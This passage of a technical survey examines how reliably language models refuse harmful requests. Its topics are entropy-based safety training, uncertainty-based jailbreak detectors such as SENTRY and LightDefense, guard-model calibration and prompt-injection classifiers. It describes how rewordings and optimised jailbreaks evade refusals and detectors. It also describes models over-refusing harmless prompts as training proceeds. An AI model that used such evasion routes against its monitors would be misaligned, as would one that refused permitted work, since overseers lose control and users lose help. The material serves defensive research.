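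The changes at a temperature of 0 need a different explanation, since the model should give the same reply every time. Small rounding differences on the graphics processors probably changed some replies. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to only 17.6% of requests. The judge also labeled some identical texts differently, which caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 changed decisions at this temperature.

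Larsen estimates that the median number of attempts needed for a model to comply is two, but only across the 454 combinations of model and request, about 13% of the total, in which at least one of the 20 replies complied. Requests with a much smaller chance of success would mostly be missing from this group, so the median doesn't describe a typical harmful request.

Decisions were least stable where the right decision was unclear. By Larsen's measure, decisions were unstable for 89% of 112 requests about copyrighted material and for none of 15 requests about self-harm. The four models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may behave differently. The study also used plain requests, so it doesn't show how stable a model's decisions are under a jailbreak.

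*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that temperature had a smaller effect on the average failure rate. The share of acceptable replies fell from about 94.6% at a temperature of 0 to 92.4% at 1.

### Changes across near-identical wordings

A temperature of 0 removes most of the randomness, but a small change of wording can still change whether the model refuses. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tested this with groups of near-paraphrases, about 10,000 harmless prompts in all, many of which resemble harmful ones. For every prompt a model refused, the researchers found the five most similar prompts it had accepted and calculated a confusion score. The score combines differences in word meaning, word probabilities and how predictable the whole prompt is to the model. A refusal counted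 as severely confused if its score was at least 0.75.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Refusals that were severely confused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of prompts, but severe confusion was about 100 times as common in Mistral's refusals. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because the average confusion scores were close (0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen) and the threshold for severe confusion is just above Mistral's average. The scores also don't measure how likely rewording a prompt is to reverse a refusal.

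Angell and colleagues provide more direct evidence on harmful requests. They had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to create jailbreaks. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. Because p changes with the wording, an attacker who varies it may need far fewer attempts than the original wording's p would suggest.

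### Why refusals have low entropy

If uncertain refusals fail under repetition, a developer might train the model to be more certain. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETY INSTINCTS*, start from the observation that refusals have lower entropy than harmful replies. They calculate the entropy of the model's prediction at each of the T words in a reply and take the average:

average entropy = (1/T) × Σₜ H(prediction at word t)

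In 1,000 jailbreak attempts, refusals had lower average entropy in all four models:

| Model | Refusals | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.67 | 1.16 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.91 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 1.02 |

The two groups' averages differ by only about 0.6 to 1.0 standard deviations, so the groups overlap considerably. Detectors that use output entropy have to account for this overlap.

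Shen and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that models are confident when they refuse and uncertain when they comply. But low entropy can also come from stock phrases. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 60% of the time and with compliance 40% of the time. That choice has an entropy of 0.67. If the next 19 words of the refusal are completely predictable, the refusal's average entropy is only 0.67 / 20, or about 0.03. The refusal looks very confident, even though the model complies on 40% of attempts.

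### Training towards low entropy

Shen and colleagues use the gap in a training method called Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning. The model writes four replies to each prompt, and each reply's reward is its average entropy with a minus sign. Training then favours replies with above-average rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four replies have entropies of 0.4, 0.5, 1.1 and 1.2, their advantages are about +1.1, +0.8, −0.8 and −1.1. When the first two are refusals, the model learns to refuse more often. The method used about 15,000 prompts, without labels for which were harmful, and penalized the model for moving too far from its original version.

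The researchers compared it with three common methods that need outside guidance. Supervised fine-tuning copies safe replies, direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a separate model to score replies. The table shows the average share of attacks that each model resisted, over 20 kinds of jailbreak:

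| Model | Original | Supervised | DPO | RLHF | Low entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.3% | 88.3% | 98.2% | 87.8% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.6% | 86.1% | 98.1% | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.7% | 87.9% | 97.5% | 93.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.8% | 86.6% | 96.0% | 90.4% | 99.9% |

Rewarding high entropy lowered Llama 3.1 8B's defence rate from 84.3% to 72.1%, while random rewards left it almost unchanged at 85.2%, so the direction of the reward mattered.

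These 20 attacks used prompts prepared in advance with Llama 3.1 8B, so they are a weaker test than attacks aimed at the trained models. Shen and colleagues also ran three attacks that search for prompts against each model directly. They report defence rates above 89% overall, and the results for two of the attacks are consistent with that. The third attack makes random changes to a prompt. The Llama models resisted every attempt at it, but the Qwen models resisted only 71 to 89%. None of the three attacks was designed specifically to defeat low-entropy training.

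Scores on general tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming mostly stayed the same or improved, but these tests don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. Shen and colleagues warn that reducing entropy too much can cause over-refusal, and their models started refusing some harmless questions as training continued. They stopped after 30 steps because further training added little safety and increased this risk. A weaker penalty for moving away from the original model raised the defence rate to 99.7% but lowered a general reasoning score by 5.6 points.

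### More confident is not better calibrated

Low-entropy training makes refusals more confident, but the reward does not depend on whether a refusal is right. Shen and colleagues did not measure whether the training improved calibration.

Greater confidence and better calibration coincide when a model is too hesitant about a decision that is nearly always right. Suppose a model refuses a group of similar requests with probability c, and a share a of them should be refused. The calibration gap is |a − c|. If training raises the refusal probability to 100%, the gap becomes 1 − a, which is smaller only if

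a > (1 + c) / 2

If a model refuses a set of requests 90% of the time, making it always refuse them improves its calibration only if refusal is right for more than 95% of them. Clearly harmful requests meet this condition, so always refusing them improves both calibration and security.

Calibration and security may conflict when requests are ambiguous. Suppose 100 requests look alike to the model, but 60 are harmful and 40 are legitimate. A model that refuses each with 60% probability is perfectly calibrated. With one attempt at each request, it helps with 24 harmful requests and refuses 24 legitimate ones on average. A model that always refuses helps with no harmful requests, but it refuses all 40 legitimate ones and has a calibration gap of 40 points. The security benefit of always refusing grows with repetition, since after 50 attempts at each request the calibrated model would almost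 certainly have helped with all 60 harmful ones. But always refusing also means that legitimate users can't get help by trying again.

Research on mathematics shows that rewarding a model for confidence can help at first and then fail. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) improved models' answers by rewarding low entropy, in a setting where confident answers were more likely to be right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that such rewards mostly strengthen a model's existing preferences. When a small model was trained on 25 problems one at a time, it kept its initial answer, right or wrong, on 22 of them. Longer training on a large set of problems eventually lowered accuracy. Rewards based on average entropy could also lead the model to repeat itself, because repeated text is highly predictable.

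In the three problems where training changed whether the answer was right, the outcome depended on which reply tended to earn the highest reward. This could explain the over-refusal that Shen and colleagues observed. If a model refuses a harmless question on one attempt in four, the refusal may still have the lowest entropy because its wording is predictable. Training would then favour it over the three useful answers. Training could also cause the opposite error, because if all four replies to a jailbreak comply, there is no refusal to reward and training can only favour the most predictable harmful reply.

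Confidence learned on familiar inputs can also persist where it is no longer justified. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that training only for correct answers, with nothing to preserve entropy, pushes all the probability onto a single reply. The model keeps preferring that reply after small changes to the input, even when those changes make it wrong. This helps the model keep refusing a harmful request that has been slightly reworded, but it also makes the model confidently refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

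Developers can reward calibration directly, but they need to know which answers are right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier score to the usual reward for correctness, so a model does best by stating its true chance of being right. To apply this to refusals, developers would need labels showing which requests the model should refuse.

They would also need to separate estimating the chance of harm from deciding whether to refuse. A system with calibrated estimates that refuses any request with more than a 30% chance of being harmful would refuse all 100 of the ambiguous requests above, because each has a 60% chance. It would answer every request in a group where only 20% were harmful. Resending a request wouldn't change the decision, so an attacker would have to find a wording that lowers the estimate.

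## Detecting jailbreaks from the uncertainty of the output

Refusals tend to have lower entropy than harmful replies, so a system might recognise a successful jailbreak while the model is still writing. It would measure how uncertain the model is about its first few words and stop the reply if the uncertainty was too high. The method requires no list of known attacks and little extra computation.

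Several detectors that use output uncertainty work well on the models and attacks their developers chose. On other models the signal disappears or reverses, and ordinary prompts can set off so many false alarms that few alarms are real. Most of these detectors need only a score that ranks attacks above other prompts, not a calibrated probability.

### Measuring the entropy of a reply

Predictive entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability over its possible replies. For a prompt x, it is

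H(Y | x) = −Σ P(y | x) × ln P(y | x)

where the sum runs over every possible reply y. Nobody can list them all, so researchers sample N replies and estimate the entropy as

H ≈ −(1/N) × Σᵢ ln P(yᵢ | x)

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the natural logarithm of a reply's probability is the sum of the natural logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. A token with a probability of 90% lowers the total by 0.11, and one with a probability of 50% lowers it by 0.69.

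Longer replies therefore have higher totals. If every token adds 0.5, a 100-token refusal scores 50 and a 600-token answer scores 300, even though the model's uncertainty is the same at every token. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect.

The detectors are based on the hypothesis that a successful jailbreak makes a model's reply uncertain, because it takes the model outside the situations that its safety training covered. A model that has learned to refuse should be confident when it refuses a harmful request with no jailbreak or answers a harmless one.

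### A first test on three requests

Steindl, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) tested part of this hypothesis directly in *Linguistic Obfuscation Attacks and Large Language Model Uncertainty*. They took three harmful requests that Llama 2 refuses and used an existing attack to rewrite them in convoluted language. They sampled 25 replies to each version from the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models and measured the entropy. They also had the larger model simplify each attack prompt, as a possible defence, and measured the entropy again.

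| Subject | Model | Plain request | Attack | Ratio | Attack after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 7B | 164 | 339 | 2.1 | 213 |
| Fake news | 70B | 95 | 261 | 2.7 | 121 |
| Explosives | 7B | 144 | 311 | 2.2 | 182 |
| Explosives | 70B | 90 | 247 | 2.7 | 93 |
| Racist website | 7B | 119 | 390 | 3.3 | 146 |
| Racist website | 70B | 79 | 287 | 3.6 | 132 |

Entropy was two to four times higher under attack in every case, and simplifying the prompt removed most of the increase. The larger model was less uncertain overall, but the attack raised its entropy by a larger factor.

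Reply length may explain part of the difference. The values are high enough to look like totals over whole replies, which could run to 600 tokens, and refusals are usually short. Length probably doesn't explain all of it, since Shen and colleagues found higher entropy in harmful replies even after averaging over words. A bigger problem is that the experiment included no harmless requests in the same convoluted language. Those requests might also have produced high entropy, in which case the measure would detect odd wording rather than attacks.

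### How SENTRY works

Some of the same researchers later built a detector, SENTRY, which Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) describe in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*. It works as follows:

1. The model writes the first ten tokens of its reply, always choosing the most probable one.
2. SENTRY searches them for common refusal phrases. If it finds one, it treats the attack as having failed.
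3. For each token, it computes −ln P(token), which is high when the model was unsure.
4. It estimates each token's importance by deleting the token and measuring how much the meaning of the sentence changes. It then scales the importances so that they add up to one.
5. It multiplies each token's uncertainty by its importance and adds up the results.
6. It flags the prompt if the score is above the 75th percentile of scores for harmless prompts.

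Suppose a reply has three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 99%, and importances of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The score is 0.2 × 0.11 + 0.7 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.51. A plain average would be 0.27. The weighting raises the score because the least probable token is also the most important.

This score depends only on the probabilities of the chosen tokens, so it is a measure of confidence, although the paper calls it an entropy. A score of 0.15 corresponds to a typical token probability of 86%, and a score of 0.44 to 64%.

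Rubenbauer and colleagues tested SENTRY with 50 harmless prompts, 50 plain harmful ones and 50 attacks. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, using the version of this guard model that has 1 billion parameters. The table shows the average of the middle half of SENTRY's scores for each kind of prompt. It also shows each detector's F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attacks caught):

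F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | Harmless | Plain harmful | Attack | SENTRY F1 | Llama Guard F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
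| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

The results for Llama 3 8B fit the hypothesis well, with low scores for both kinds of plain prompt and high scores for attacks. SENTRY caught every attack on this model, while Llama Guard caught half but had fewer false alarms. The comparison puts Llama Guard at a disadvantage because it had to judge replies of only ten tokens, and Rubenbauer and colleagues note that it needs much more text than that.

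Falcon3 7B also fits. None of the attacks on it succeeded, and their average score was 0.09, lower than the 0.21 for harmless prompts. Failed attacks should score low, because the model confidently refuses them.

Vicuna is an exception, because its scores were slightly lower for attacks than for harmless prompts. It also answered 86% of the plain harmful requests, so it had few confident refusals to compare with. Rubenbauer and colleagues argue that SENTRY works only on models with proper safety training. In a larger test, with 200 prompts of each kind, SENTRY's F1 on Vicuna was 0.59 and Llama Guard's was 0.51, so it is uncertain how badly SENTRY fails on Vicuna. Vicuna also has no standard refusal phrase, so searching its output is an unreliable way to decide whether an attack succeeded.

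### How many alarms would be real

SENTRY's threshold flags a quarter of harmless prompts by design. This doesn't look serious in a test where a third of the prompts are attacks, and SENTRY's precision on Llama 3 8B was 0.72. But attacks are much rarer in ordinary use. If a share π of all prompts are attacks, then

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

where TPR is the share of attacks that the detector flags and FPR the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which one in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector catches every attack. It raises 1,000 real alarms and about 250,000 false ones, so only 0.4% of alarms are real.

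Half the alarms would be real only if the detector flagged no more than about one harmless prompt in 1,000. The threshold would then have to be near the 99.9th percentile of scores for harmless prompts, and 50 prompts are too few to estimate that percentile. A higher threshold would also miss more attacks.

Even the 75th percentile is hard to estimate from so few prompts. On Llama 3 8B, the 50 harmless prompts gave a threshold of 0.21. Rubenbauer and colleagues then scored prompts from a public set of 2,000. Those that the model did not refuse averaged 0.24, with the middle half between 0.13 and 0.34, so the original threshold would flag roughly half of them. Some of these prompts may be harmful, because the researchers counted a prompt as harmless whenever the reply contained no refusal phrase. Still, a difference this large suggests that a threshold set on one group of users may not suit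 another.

How much harm false alarms do depends on how the system handles flagged requests. A chatbot that refused a quarter of legitimate requests would be nearly useless, but it might be worthwhile to send flagged requests to a slower, more accurate guard model, which would then have to check only a quarter of the traffic.

### Attacks or unfamiliar text

For most models, every attack in the SENTRY tests used the same template, and only the request inside it changed. The template is long and full of irrelevant inserted words. The tests included no harmless requests in that template, so SENTRY's high scores might reflect the strange format rather than the harmful content.

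This control proved important in a study of emergent misalignment, which occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on many other subjects. *What do Uncertainty Lens tell about Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misaligned models were much more uncertain than the originals, but a control model trained on harmless examples was similarly uncertain. The study concludes that the level of uncertainty is related more to a shift in subject matter than to misconduct. It examined the effects of further training, not jailbreak prompts, but the same explanation could apply to both.

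The misaligned models did have a distinctive pattern, in which uncertain tokens tended to follow one another. The study interprets this as uncertainty about how to behave, whereas uncertainty about wording would affect isolated tokens.

### Trends in entropy across a prompt

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) also found patterns more informative than averages. Unlike SENTRY, its method measures the model's uncertainty while the model processes the prompt, before it writes anything. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers and normally predicts the next token only at the end. The researchers converted the model's internal state at a middle layer into a prediction and computed the prediction's entropy at each position in the prompt. They compared the average entropy with two measures of its trend.

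The table shows the AUROC of each measure for separating harmful requests from ordinary chat prompts. The rank correlation measures how consistently entropy rises or falls along the prompt. The last row uses the share of token-to-token steps in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
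| Rank correlation with position | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Share of steps in the typical direction | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

The trend in entropy was a more consistent signal than the average, although its direction differed between models. Entropy tended to fall over the course of harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen and to rise in Gemma, so a developer would have to determine the direction for each model. How well average entropy works also depends on the layer. At the last layer, its AUROC over six pairs of datasets was about 0.91 on Llama and 0.92 on Qwen, close to the 0.94 that the best trend measure reached at the middle layer.

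These results are less relevant to jailbreaks than the paper's subtitle suggests. The harmful prompts were plain requests from standard test sets, and Nikolenko and colleagues did not check whether the models would comply. The Llama and Gemma versions they used had not been trained to refuse, so the trend in those models can't come from a conflict between an attack and safety training.

The signal also failed when the researchers replaced ordinary chat with harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. The AUROC of the step measure fell to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma, so the harmless prompts usually scored as more suspicious than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the method responds to how a prompt is built, not to whether it is harmful. On a service where many users ask about medicines, crime or security, these harmless prompts are the most important ones for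 a detector to classify correctly.

### When a jailbreak makes the model more confident

Some attacks produce the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried treating low confidence in the first token alone as a sign of a jailbreak. Against AutoDAN, an automated attack that optimises its prompts, this worked well on Llama 2 7B (AUROC 0.89). On Vicuna, the AUROC was 0.17 for the 7B version and 0.05 for the larger one, which means the jailbreaks usually produced more confidence than harmless prompts.

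This reversal happens because an automated search is designed to make an agreeable opening more probable. If it succeeds completely, the model is very confident when it starts to comply.

Chen and colleagues improved detection by starting every prompt with a short reassuring instruction, such as a statement that the model is a good assistant. The instruction raised the model's confidence more on harmless prompts than on jailbreaks, perhaps because a jailbreak draws the model's attention away from the instruction. With this addition and an adjusted temperature, the AUROC on the smaller Vicuna rose from 0.17 to 0.80.

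Measuring the agreement between several replies has a related weakness. Semantic entropy groups sampled replies by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. If three of five replies refuse and two comply, the entropy is 0.67. It is zero if all five refuse or if all five comply in the same way. A jailbreak that works every time can therefore look as safe as a consistent refusal.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a test of this method that AI agents designed and ran almost entirely by themselves. Semantic entropy missed 85 to 98% of harmful prompts on Llama and Qwen models. Most of the misses were prompts that the models consistently refused, so those misses do little harm. The test also used a simplified version of semantic entropy, so it is modest evidence against the method in general.

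### A defence that treats low uncertainty as dangerous

*LightDefense* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses uncertainty in the opposite direction from SENTRY. It makes a refusal more likely by adjusting the probabilities of the first three tokens of a reply, and the model's uncertainty determines the size of the adjustment.

The researchers first collected safe and unsafe replies to 26 harmful requests and calculated how much more probable each token was at the start of a safe reply. During use, the defence adds α times this difference to the token's score. To set α, it makes small changes to the prompt and compares the model's replies. The uncertainty u is one minus the average similarity of the replies, and

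α = 4 × exp(0.6 − u) if u ≤ 0.6, and α = 0 otherwise

A prompt with an uncertainty of 0.3 gets a strength of 5.4, while one with an uncertainty of 0.7 gets no intervention.

This rule assumes that harmful prompts produce consistent replies. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.86 between uncertainty and a prompt's harmfulness, as rated by Google's Perspective API, a tool for detecting toxic comments. They suggest that harmful requests use specific, unambiguous language. Harmless requests are also often open-ended, so replies to them can differ without any conflict in the model.

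On Vicuna, the defence reduced compliance with unsafe test prompts from 92% to 4%. The comparison with a fixed strength shows what the uncertainty score contributed:

| Defence on Vicuna | Unsafe prompts that succeeded | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 97.8% |
| Fixed strength | 2% | 62.2% |
| Strength set by uncertainty | 4% | 96.2% |

Changing the token probabilities stopped the attacks, and worked slightly better when the strength of the change was fixed. The uncertainty score helped by keeping the change from affecting most harmless prompts.

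SENTRY and LightDefense can both work because they measure different things. SENTRY uses the probability of each token in one reply, while LightDefense compares whole replies. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) shows that post-training can affect these two quantities differently. In one model, training on pairs of better and worse replies (DPO) reduced the entropy per token by 34%, from 1.18 to 0.78. The paper reports that variety between replies can fall much further. Even on questions where all the sampled replies meant the same thing, entropy per token carried a weak signal, with an AUROC of 0.60. A developer therefore can't assume that "high uncertainty" means the same thing for every detector, or even that it is always evidence for a jailbreak rather than against one.

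### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who can search for a prompt that gets a harmful reply may also be able to search for one that gets a confident harmful reply. Carlini and Wagner defeated image detectors in the same way, by searching for images that also evaded the detector.

Among these studies, only Chen and colleagues report an attack optimised against their detector. With full access to Vicuna 7B and the detector, the attack reduced the detector's AUROC to 0.48, no better than guessing. When they built the attack on a different model and used it on Vicuna, the AUROC stayed around 0.9. The detector may therefore stop attackers who can only develop their attacks on other models. The experiment doesn't cover attackers who send many prompts to the real system and learn from which ones are blocked.

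Rubenbauer and colleagues state that SENTRY assumes attackers will not optimise their prompts against its score, and Nikolenko and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. Yang and colleagues call one of their five attacks adaptive, but a simple filter for improbable text also stopped it completely, which suggests it was not designed to evade detection.

### Ranking and calibration

SENTRY only needs scores that rank prompts usefully. Its threshold is a percentile, so doubling every score would double the threshold and flag the same prompts. AUROC, the main measure in two of the other studies, also depends only on the order of the scores. LightDefense uses the size of its uncertainty score but sets its threshold and strength by experiment, so the score doesn't have to match any actual frequency.

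Calibration would matter if a developer wanted to estimate the probability of an attack from an alarm. If a detector catches every attack and flags a quarter of other prompts, 67% of its alarms are correct in a test where a third of the prompts are attacks. A developer who reported a 67% probability for each alarm would be perfectly calibrated on that test. On a service where one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, only 0.4% of the alarms would be correct, even though the detector ranks prompts the same way.

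Changing the chatbot's own probabilities could affect detection too. Chen and colleagues found that Llama was often almost certain of its first token for both jailbreaks and harmless prompts, which leaves little difference to detect. They therefore divided the model's scores by a temperature, which can change the order of two prompts because a chatbot chooses among thousands of tokens. In their example, one prompt gives three tokens scores of 10, 9 and 1, and another gives them scores of 10, 8 and 8:

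| Temperature | Confidence, first prompt | Confidence, second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 79% |
| 2 | 62% | 58% |

The higher temperature reverses the order. With the reassuring instruction already in place, adjusting the temperature raised the AUROC against AutoDAN from 0.94 to 0.96 on Llama 2 and from 0.84 to 0.89 on Guanaco, another open model. But Chen and colleagues chose the temperature that best separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts, which may not be the one that makes confidence match accuracy. To learn whether calibration itself helps, researchers would have to choose the temperature only to make confidence match accuracy, then measure how well the detector works.

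## Calibration of the classifiers that screen prompts and replies

A guard model estimates the probability that a prompt or reply is harmful. Calibrating the guard makes this estimate more accurate but usually doesn't help it detect more attacks. Calibration is most useful when a system has to select which cases need a slower check.

### From label scores to a decision

Most guard models are language models fine-tuned to answer with a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". The relative scores of the two labels give the probability of harm. A guard can classify the prompt before the chatbot answers, or classify the reply.

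The system can then pass the text, block it, or escalate it to a human or a slower program. In the earlier example of a filter's threshold, missing a harmful prompt cost 7 and blocking a harmless one cost 3. Suppose a review costs 1 and always reaches the right decision. At a probability of harm p, the expected costs are

pass: 7p, block: 3 × (1 − p), review: 1

To minimize expected loss, the system should pass a prompt when p, the probability that it is harmful, is below 14%, block it when p is above 67%, and send it for review in between. These limits are right only if the probabilities are accurate. If 20% of the prompts that the guard scores at 5% are harmful, passing them causes an average loss of 1.4 per prompt, so the system should have sent them for review.

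### Nine guard models under attack

Liu and colleagues tested nine open guard models on 12 sets of prompts and replies. The guards tended to be overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions on one set of prompts with more than 90% confidence. The table shows the ECEs of the six guards that can classify prompts. The plain harmful requests are one of the seven general benchmarks. The jailbreak set contains prompts from several attack methods and the replies they produced.

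| Guard | Seven benchmarks, average | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts | Replies to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 68.1% | 69.3% | 30.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 30.3% | 59.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 8.8% | 46.2% | 20.8% |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7% | 50.5% | 40.4% | 21.5% |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0% | 59.4% | 54.4% | 12.1% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 6.3% | 34.9% | 13.1% |

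Every guard was worse calibrated on jailbreak prompts than on the benchmarks as a whole. But most of the benchmarks mix harmful and harmless prompts, while the jailbreak set is built from harmful requests, so it is fairer to compare the jailbreaks with plain harmful requests. Disguising the requests raised the ECE of Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard by about 30 to 37 points. The other three guards were already badly calibrated on the plain requests, and the disguise either barely changed their ECE or lowered it.

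The guards were better calibrated on replies than on jailbreak prompts, so a system that checks replies can act on more reliable probabilities. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because an attack changes the prompt more than the harmful reply it produces.

WildGuard's result on the jailbreak prompts looks contradictory. It had an F1 of 92.8%, the best of the six, but its ECE was still 34.9%. F1 depends only on the verdicts, while ECE also depends on the confidence attached to them. If all the prompts were harmful, there were no false alarms, and an F1 of 92.8% means that WildGuard flagged a share R of them, where

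2R / (1 + R) = 0.928, so R ≈ 0.87

The guard was therefore wrong on about 13% of the prompts. Confidence never exceeds 100%, so overconfidence can add no more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, and at least 21 of the 35 points must come from underconfidence in correct verdicts. For example, WildGuard would have an ECE of 35% if it flagged 87 of 100 attacks with 75% confidence and passed the other 13 as safe with near certainty.

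A single temperature can't correct both errors, because raising it lowers confidence in right verdicts as well as wrong ones. Temperature scaling reduced WildGuard's ECE on the jailbreak prompts only from 34.9% to 34.3%, and the average ECE across the six guards from 51% to 49%. Liu and colleagues had fitted the temperatures on 450 ordinary prompts, which don't resemble these attacks.

Contextual calibration worked better, lowering the average to 44%. This method measures the guard's bias towards one label by running it on an empty prompt, then divides each label's probability by the probability that label received on the empty prompt. Unlike temperature scaling, it can change verdicts. WildGuard gives an empty prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of harm by 0.995 / 0.005, or 199. This raises a 1% probability of harm to 67%.

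The correction lowered WildGuard's ECE on plain harmful requests from 6.3% to 0.1%, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on a benchmark where about two thirds of the prompts are safe. A guard that flags every prompt with certainty has an ECE of zero on a test set made up only of attacks, so a developer who measures calibration only on attacks could rate this useless guard as excellent.

### Low calibration error and missed harm

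*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared models on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Six of the models were general-purpose chat models told to act as moderators. The table shows the five that Hu ranked.

| Model | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | ECE, all items | ECE, harmful | ECE, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 54.1% | 9.8% | 12.7% | 31.0% | 6.3% |
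| Gemma 2 9B | 7.5% | 27.2% | 16.8% | 7.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.1% | 15.1% | 19.5% | 25.0% | 13.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 40.3% | 19.7% | 8.5% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7% | 84.8% | 36.8% | 3.0% | 73.0% |

OLMo had the lowest ECE but missed more than half of the harmful items. Llama had the highest ECE and missed only 8% of them, but it also flagged 85% of the harmless items. OLMo's ECE was low because of its modest confidence rather than good moderation. It was right on 68% of items with an average confidence of roughly 80%, while Llama was right on 54% with a confidence of about 90%.

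The sixth model, Qwen2.5 32B, had an ECE of 12.6%, almost the same as OLMo's, but it missed only 8.7% of harmful items, about a sixth of OLMo's rate. It flagged 18.6% of harmless items. Hu left it out of the ranking because it ran at reduced numerical precision on some benchmarks.

OLMo's tendency to answer "do not flag" may partly be a tendency to choose a particular letter. The models answered by choosing option A or B, and when Hu swapped the two letters, OLMo and Gemma sometimes changed from missing too much to flagging too much, or the reverse. Error rates like these therefore apply only to one wording of the task.

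Hu then fitted a temperature to each model on half of the items and measured calibration on the other half. This reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 and changed no decisions, consistent with the earlier proof. The fitted temperature for Llama was 9, which lowers a confidence of 95% to 58%, much closer to the model's accuracy.

Hu also tested four dedicated guards. Their average ECE was 13%, compared with 20.5% for the general-purpose models, and all four raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose average. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. A request that falls outside a guard's policy may get past it without a jailbreak.

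### Prompt-injection detectors

A related kind of classifier screens for prompt injection, an attempt to make an AI system follow instructions that its developer or user did not authorise. An attacker might hide these instructions in a web page or document that the system will read. A jailbreak tries to get a model to do something it was trained to refuse, whereas an injected instruction, such as a request to forward an email, can be dangerous only because an outsider gave it. The two can overlap, since a user may try to override the developer's instructions to get a harmful answer.

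In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested whether calibration reduces a detector's false alarms. They trained two small language models, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, to detect prompt injections, and both had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test prompts. They then tried 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security, system prompts or the behaviour of AI models. A simpler detector based on word counts gave one of these, a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking, an 85% probability of being an attack.

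| Detector | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 1.14% | 0.52% | 38.3% | 38.3% |
| DistilBERT | 1.14% | 0.49% | 47.0% | 47.0% |

Temperature scaling halved the ECE but removed none of the false alarms. It cannot change which prompts are flagged at a fixed threshold of 50%, so the confidence of the false alarms is more informative. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32% of the harmless prompts an attack probability of at least 90%. Only a very high threshold would let those prompts through, and it would also let through more real attacks. Shire and Kim tried every threshold, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or above while holding false alarms to 10% on the harmless prompts they had taken from public collections. The lowest false-alarm rate DeBERTa could reach on those prompts while meeting the F1 requirement was about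 23%.

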